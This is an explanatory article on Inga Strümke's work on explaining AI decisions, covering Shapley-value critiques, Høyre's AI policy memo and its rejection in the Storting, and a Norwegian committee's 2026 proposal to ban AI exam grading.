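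The method's popularity owes much to Shapley's proof that its formula is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable rules, or axioms. The credits must add up to the total, features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a feature that never changes anything must get zero. If two games are added together, a feature's credit in the combined game must be the sum of its credits in the two games. A feature can still be relevant if it gets zero credit, as debt was in the loan example.

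Critics have questioned whether the axioms suit this use. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why the importance of features should be additive when they interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which every feature gets the same share of the prediction, whatever its own value.

The loan example poses a problem for a legal duty to explain. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with an estimate of at least 65 per cent. Based on income alone, the applicant's estimate would have been 60 per cent and the bank would have refused her, so she got the loan because of the debt information. If the bank told her that income counted for 30 points and debt for none, the explanation would mislead her even though the arithmetic was correct. The same can happen when the bank refuses a loan.

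The values also don't show what would happen if she paid off the debt, which is probably what she most wants to know. They compare a model that has the debt information with one that lacks it, and lacking information about debt is different from having no debt. To answer her, the bank should set the debt to zero and run the model again.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a formula is not enough under the GDPR, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A bank can do that without Shapley values, though it still has to choose which changes to report.

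### What her own studies found

Strümke has herself criticised careless use of Shapley values. In *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen examined the method as a way to choose which features a model should include. They built small artificial examples in which the axioms work against that goal, then tested the resulting ideas in simulations with several versions of the method. They concluded that the axioms do not, in general, make Shapley values a good tool for selecting features.

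If a model already has an applicant's salary, her income tax may add nothing, but its Shapley value still includes credit for the orders in which it is added before salary. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that a redundant variable can get a larger value than all the variables needed for the prediction combined. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also warns that irrelevant variables can get values above zero. A bank that used a high Shapley value to justify collecting personal data might therefore be collecting data it does not need.

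The method can still be useful. In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2025), Tempel, Ihlen, Adde and colleagues, with Strümke as a co-author, used Shapley values to find which points on the body mattered most to models that classify movements, including one for cerebral palsy. When they disturbed those points inside the models, performance fell more than when they disturbed random points.

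A second study on cerebral palsy tested two other methods, CAM and Grad-CAM, which are meant to highlight the parts of the input that influence a prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Cerebral Palsy*, Pellano, Strümke, Groos and colleagues (2025) applied them to a set of models that predict the condition from videos of infants' movements. They measured whether the highlighted body points affected the prediction, and whether the explanations stayed similar after small changes to the data. Both methods did reasonably well, but neither was consistently better, and results varied between models.

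This is encouraging for doctors who want to check that a model uses the infant's movements rather than something irrelevant, but it does not show that the prediction is right. The measures are also uncertain. In *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), an earlier study of movement recognition, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen found that a standard test of whether an explanation matches what the model does could be unreliable for the model they used.

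Amann, Vetter, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), again including Strümke, asked whether explanations are always worth having. In *To explain or not to explain?*, they studied a system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. They worked through scenarios rather than running an experiment, and considered the technology, its users and the system's role in the decision. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on all of these and on how well others have validated the system, so each system needs its own assessment.

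Strümke can consistently support both this position and the Høyre memo's, which seems stricter, as long as the memo's rule applies only to public decisions and not to all AI. A dispatcher has seconds to act and mainly needs to know how often the alarm is right, while someone who loses a benefit has weeks to appeal and needs reasons they can dispute.

### Are large models still so hard to explain?

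The memo's premise about larger models was a common view in 2023, but research in late 2026 has weakened it somewhat. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a network's individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

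If these results hold for other models, a model's size is less of an obstacle than the committee assumed, and experts could inspect large models more easily. A rejected applicant would not benefit directly, because the decision depends on a great many neurons together, and a list of what each neuron does does not yet give the applicant a reason to dispute.

### The dispute over language models in August 2026

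At Arendalsuka, Strümke and John Markus Lervik debated whether a system built on a language model must remain probabilistic. The debate raised the related question of whether a company can trust a system containing a model it cannot fully predict. Ruud thinks they were talking past each other, because she described the language model and he described the system a company can build around it.

Ruud recalls an earlier warning from Strümke, who described ChatGPT in the newspaper VG as "a language model, not an information model". He accepts this, but he has worked on company search systems for more than 15 years and has seen answers improve greatly when a model works from a limited set of documents. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches the company's data and the model writes an answer from the results. However, Ruud sells AI for a living,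 so he has an interest in customers trusting it.

Strümke is right on the narrow point that some uncertainty remains in the whole system if a language model interprets the question. The customer in Ruud's accounting example is called Hansen, one of Norway's most common surnames. If the model picks the wrong Hansen, the system will give an accurate figure for the wrong customer.

Lervik and Ruud have the better argument about what companies can do with this uncertainty. The system can record which customer it looked up, so an employee can find the mistake without understanding the model's neurons. A lookup needs no further explanation. The record would help much less if the company let the model decide whether Hansen should get more time to pay, because the accounting system would contain the balance but not the reason for the decision.

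## Her part in Norwegian committees and political processes

In 2023 Strümke co-wrote two articles calling for political leadership on AI. One, in Altinget, placed the responsibility with the prime minister. In the other, she and the philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri asked for a technology minister. The government appointed Karianne Tung minister of digitalisation that October, and by January 2024 Tung had her own ministry.

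Tung's appointment came close to what Strümke and Sterri had asked for, but it did not make AI the prime minister's job. A technology minister has time to learn the subject but cannot tell the ministers of health, education or justice what to do. The prime minister can settle disagreements between them but has many other duties.

Tung soon ran into this limit. In January 2024 she had to answer 20 proposals on AI from Høyre members of the Storting. The proposals had grown out of the party's expert committee, where Strümke was a member. On health, culture and schools, Tung's reply mostly passed on the views of the ministries in charge.

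### The expert committee and its memo

Høyre was in government when Norway got its first national AI strategy in January 2020. By 2023 the party was in opposition and thought the strategy was out of date, especially after the launch of ChatGPT. It appointed the expert committee and held three days of hearings with companies and organisations, on 7–9 August according to the Norwegian lawyers' association (Juristforbundet, 2023). The committee delivered its memo in the first week of October.

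It had 13 experts and four members of the Storting. Paul Chaffey, a former state secretary, chaired it. Most of the experts came from business and the technology industry, including the investor Silvija Seres and Shahzad Rana, a former technology director at Microsoft Norway. The membership list describes only two people as researchers, Strümke and Cecilie Hellestveit, who works on war and international law. Høyre called the experts independent and said they generally had no ties to the party, though some did. Strümke's membership is therefore not evidence that she supports Høyre.

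Besides explanations and human appeals, the committee recommended that Norway should

- review existing law to find out where it fails to deal with AI,
- prepare early for the AI Act,
- study an approval scheme, similar to the one for medicines, for systems that could kill or seriously injure people,
- give one authority the mandate to supervise algorithms,
- create an independent advisory body modelled on Bioteknologirådet, the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board.

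The fourth recommendation is close to Strümke's own earlier position. She called for a separate supervisor for algorithms in May 2023, five months before the memo. The approval scheme is harder to connect to her personally.

The committee did not want AI rules as strict as those for gene technology. Høyre gave its reasons in the party report, which builds on the memo. Norway has special laws and authorities for biotechnology, genetic modification and nuclear material, and Høyre thought this strictness might have held back Norwegian innovation. AI also has many harmless and valuable uses, and in the party's view, developing it does not in itself raise as many ethical problems as the possible health effects of genetic modification or the handling of radioactive waste. The party therefore preferred to grade the rules by risk, as the EU had proposed.

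This argument is convincing for most uses of AI. It would make little sense to regulate a system that plans work shifts as if it were a new organism. The argument is weaker for general-purpose AI models, because a developer cannot know everything people will use such a model for, and the model may have a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen a use for it. The claim about lost innovation is cautious, and the party gave no example of a product that the biotechnology rules had stopped.

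### Approving AI like medicines

The approval scheme, the most unusual of the recommendations, addresses a problem of liability. One company may develop a general model, a second adapt it to a particular task, and a third sell the finished product. They can usually agree on who pays if something goes wrong. But if a mistake could kill someone, the second and third companies may refuse to accept any of the risk, leaving all of it with the first. The first company may then decide not to offer the model for that purpose, even if the product would have saved lives.

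Høyre wanted Norway to study regulating the most dangerous AI systems like medicines, which pose a similar problem. Drug developers must document side effects and how often they occur before selling a drug, and once the authorities approve it, the developers have only limited liability for the known side effects. Under the AI proposal, an independent third party would test a system before its release, and the company's liability would be limited after approval. The party's example was self-driving cars, which might reduce road deaths even though people tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from human drivers.

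The scheme would cover far fewer systems than the AI Act's high-risk category, and the party pointed out that it was using "high risk" in a different sense. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but such software would hardly need this kind of approval, since it does not cause deaths.

The comparison with medicines has at least two weaknesses. Companies update software all the time, while an approved drug stays the same, so the authorities would have to decide which updates require a new test. Limited liability also means that someone else has to pay when an approved system injures a person. Norwegian law solves this for cars through compulsory insurance, which pays an injured pedestrian regardless of fault, but dangerous AI systems in other fields may have no such arrangement. The party suggested liability insurance, along with a duty for suppliers to know their customers,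 as banks must under the law against money laundering. Insurance could pay the victims, but the companies would then still pay for part of the risk.

### From the memo to the Storting

Høyre discussed the memo internally and then published its own report, whose proposals are the party's rather than Strümke's. Six Høyre members of the Storting then put forward the 20 proposals in Representantforslag 46 S (2023–2024), where the distinction is even clearer. Three of the six, Linda Hofstad Helleland, Anne Kristine Linnestad and Margret Hagerup, had sat on the expert committee.

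The Storting's committee on local government and public administration asked Tung for her assessment, and she replied on 12 January (Tung, 2024, *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens*). On 7 March, the committee recommended rejecting the whole package (Stortinget, *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Representantforslag*, Innst. 228 S, 2023–2024). The table shows what happened to the proposals closest to the memo. Rødt is the Red Party, on the far left.

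| Proposal | Tung's reply | Support in the Storting committee |
|---|---|---|
| Review which laws are unclear when applied to AI | A single review cannot do the job | Høyre and Rødt |
| Study ways to approve systems whose errors could be very serious | The AI Act will set requirements for such products | Høyre and Rødt |
| Assess how well the AI Act suits Norway, and how to introduce it as fast as possible | The Act is relevant to the EEA and preparations are under way | Høyre |
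| Make sure that supervisors cooperate on AI | A study of the supervisory structure should be ready by summer 2024 | Høyre and Rødt |
| Create an independent AI council | Existing bodies already do this work | Høyre |

Some of the memo's ideas had been weakened or dropped before Tung saw them. The requirement for explanations and human appeals came first among the party report's main measures on regulation but is missing from the 20 proposals, although the proposed legal review was to pay special attention to openness and legal protection. The single authority for algorithms was also no longer a separate proposal. The party asked instead for cooperation between existing supervisors and for the advisory council, which Høyre's members on the Storting committee hoped would later become a supervisor with powers set out in law. They had set aside 10 million kroner for the council in the party's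 alternative budget for 2024.

The position on the AI Act changed too. The memo recommended early preparation, and the party report kept this recommendation, proposing for instance that Norway start work on the necessary regulations. But the report also called for an assessment of whether the law suited Norwegian interests. In the Storting, Høyre asked for that assessment and for the fastest way to introduce the law. The request for an assessment makes the proposal more hesitant than Strümke's position in 2024, when she argued that Norway should adopt the AI Act.

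### Why the proposals failed

Tung mainly argued that the government was already working on the aims of the package, which she did not reject. On the legal review, she referred to a working group led by the Ministry of Justice. The group had concluded that Norwegian law is mostly technology-neutral and therefore applies whether or not someone uses AI. It advised each sector to deal with gaps as they appeared.

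Høyre agreed with much of this, and noted in its own report that the law already restricts surveillance at work and forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not AI is used. It disagreed about who should look for gaps in the law. A sector that reviews its own laws knows them well, but it may miss problems that fall between ministries, such as a system trained on health data and used by an employer. A single review could catch these, but it would take a long time and might be out of date when it was finished.

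The members from the two governing parties, Labour and the Centre Party, accepted Tung's argument that the government was already dealing with the proposals, partly through its work on a new digitalisation strategy. Strümke had spoken at the launch of that work in June 2023, so she had contributed both to Høyre's policy and to the process that the governing parties used as a reason to vote against it. Her talk is little evidence, however, of what ended up in the strategy.

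The Progress Party also supported rejection, while stressing that Norway and its allies should have common laws on AI. The Socialist Left Party (SV) backed eight of Høyre's proposals, including better further education in AI and a study of how data centres affect the economy, but joined the recommendation to reject the package. SV and Rødt opposed an AI council because Norway already had Teknologirådet, which keeps the Storting informed about new technology.

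The full Storting had the final decision, but the four parties behind the recommendation held a clear majority there and could defeat every proposal.

SV and Rødt warned strongly against leaving the development of AI to private international technology companies, and called for democratic control over what people use it for and who owns the data. Their position is closer to what Strümke has said about secrecy, power and capital than Høyre's promise of a "technology-optimistic" policy with solutions instead of bans. She does not necessarily agree with the two parties' remedies, however. SV, for example, had proposed licensing companies that collect data and halting new commercial AI tools in the public sector until rules were in place.

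The Storting committee invited only written submissions on the package, so Strümke could not have spoken at a hearing on it. She is not known to have spoken at any Storting hearing on AI, or to have responded in her own name to the 2025 consultation on KI-loven.

Parts of the memo's programme have since become policy in some form. The government prepared for the AI Act but missed the goal of applying it at the same time as the EU, which Tung had repeated in her reply. Nkom is to be the central contact point and coordinate supervision, but it will share supervisory power with other authorities. KI-Norge gives advice, but it is not the free-standing council Høyre wanted. The memo deserves little credit for these changes, because the AI Act itself requires countries to appoint supervisors, and the government's working group had started in June 2023, before the experts delivered anything.

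### Advice on ethics and research money

When the memo came out, Strümke was also a board member of the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics. The same year, she took part in the Research Council of Norway's expert group on AI funding. The government had promised at least one billion kroner over five years for research on AI and digital technology. One of the three main areas was the consequences of these technologies for society, including democracy, trust and legal protection.

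The expert group wrote in Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* that the billion kroner alone would give limited opportunities to solve all the problems, but that a separate programme could set a direction for research, which other projects and new policies could follow up. This caution seems justified, since a billion kroner spread evenly over five years is 200 million a year for everything from algorithms to law. The memo is a joint text, but it is compatible with Strümke's later call for independent research.

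### The committee on AI in higher education

Strümke's most recent appointment was to a committee on AI in higher education, which the government set up on 21 March 2025 under Anders Malthe-Sørenssen, a physics professor at the University of Oslo. Digi.no's *Regjeringen med eget utvalg for KI i høyere utdanning* lists her among the members. The committee was to examine how AI affects teaching, exams and students' working habits, advise institutions and authorities, and deliver an NOU by 1 October 2026.

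The minister for research and higher education asked for advice on exams sooner than that. The committee, Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget, sent its *Foreløpige vurderinger* (2025) to the ministry on 16 December 2025, with recommendations on exams, grading and the explanations students can ask for when they receive a grade. It stressed that it had not finished discussing these subjects. Strümke attended the meeting where the members discussed the draft, according to the committee's *Referat fra fjerde utvalgsmøte* (2026).

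Strümke was absent from the committee's fifth meeting, where the chair reported that he had applied for more time, according to Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget's *Referat fra femte utvalgsmøte* (2026). She attended the sixth, and by then the ministry had moved the deadline to 6 November, as Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget's *Referat fra sjette utvalgsmøte* (2026) records. The committee met the new deadline, and the ministry published the report that day as NOU 2026: 14, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Kunstig intelligens i høyere utdanning* (2026).

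The clearest rule it proposes is a ban on AI in exam grading. Forskerforum's *Vil forby KI-sensur* reports that the committee thinks it is already possible to build systems that often grade as well as academics, and that these could reduce the need for two examiners. The committee still rejects AI grading, even as support for a human examiner. One main reason is that it can be hard to check how the system reached its assessment. The committee also believes current law does not allow AI grading, and it recommends that universities explicitly ban it in their contracts with examiners to prevent hidden use.

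The AI Act would not require such a strict rule, because it classifies systems that assess students as high-risk rather than prohibited. The committee's reasoning is closer to the demand in the Høyre memo that important decisions be verifiable. Strümke belonged to both committees, but this does not show that she wrote either passage. Forskerforum presents the ban as the view of the whole committee, and no dissent from her is known.

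Besides its objections about legal protection, the committee cites two trials in which AI systems avoided the top and bottom of the grading scale. A system can do this and still look accurate. If 10 out of 100 students deserve an A or an F, a system that never gives either grade could grade the other 90 correctly, but it would be wrong about the students for whom the result matters most. The committee also fears that AI may undervalue answers that are both original and academically strong.

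Two researchers at the University of Oslo, Stefan Schauber and Gunnar Rye Bergersen, laughed when Forskerforum's reporter told them about the ban. Schauber thinks it comes five years too late, because his impression from talking to colleagues is that many teachers already use AI to check students' answers. Both have had good experiences with using AI to mark short written answers, and Schauber believes it works for texts of up to 500 words if the marking guide is good. He also sees a use for AI as a shared co-examiner. When several people divide a pile of exams, some mark more strictly than others, and a system that reads the whole pile can reveal the difference.

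That is a good argument against treating human grading as the safe alternative, since students can't easily check an examiner's judgement either, but it is a weaker argument for letting AI decide grades. The committee and Schauber are closer on a more limited use, in which the examiner sets the grade without seeing the system's answer and the system then flags cases where its assessment differs. The committee wants more research and sees this as a long-term possibility, while Schauber calls it low-hanging fruit and would recheck a fail grade whenever the examiner's and the AI's assessments differ.

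The committee is more positive about letting AI write the explanations of grades, though it wants more research and says the law would have to change. Norsk studentorganisasjon, the national students' union, called this a double standard. Although an explanation does not decide the grade, a student uses it to judge whether to appeal, and a language model can write a convincing justification for a B without knowing why the examiner gave one. The explanation would be more reliable if the examiner wrote down the main reasons while grading and the model only turned them into readable text.

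The committee is concerned about students' learning as well as cheating. Urke (2026) reports in *Selma droppet KI for å lære mer* that the committee warns that quick answers from AI can come at the expense of learning, which also worried Strümke in 2024. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text offers little help. Oksholen (2026), in *KI-detektorer er ikke veien å gå*, quotes the objection that it may flag a student who did all the thinking but let AI polish the language, while a student who let AI do the intellectual work can avoid detection by rewriting the text a little.

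Breaches of the ban on AI grading are also hard to detect. Bergersen asked whether someone is supposed to go through examiners' computers regularly. Honest examiners can learn the rule from a clause in the contract, and the clause makes it easier to react when a breach is discovered, but it will not reveal many breaches. The ministry has sent the NOU out for consultation, and the report's proposals remain advice until the universities or the authorities act on them.
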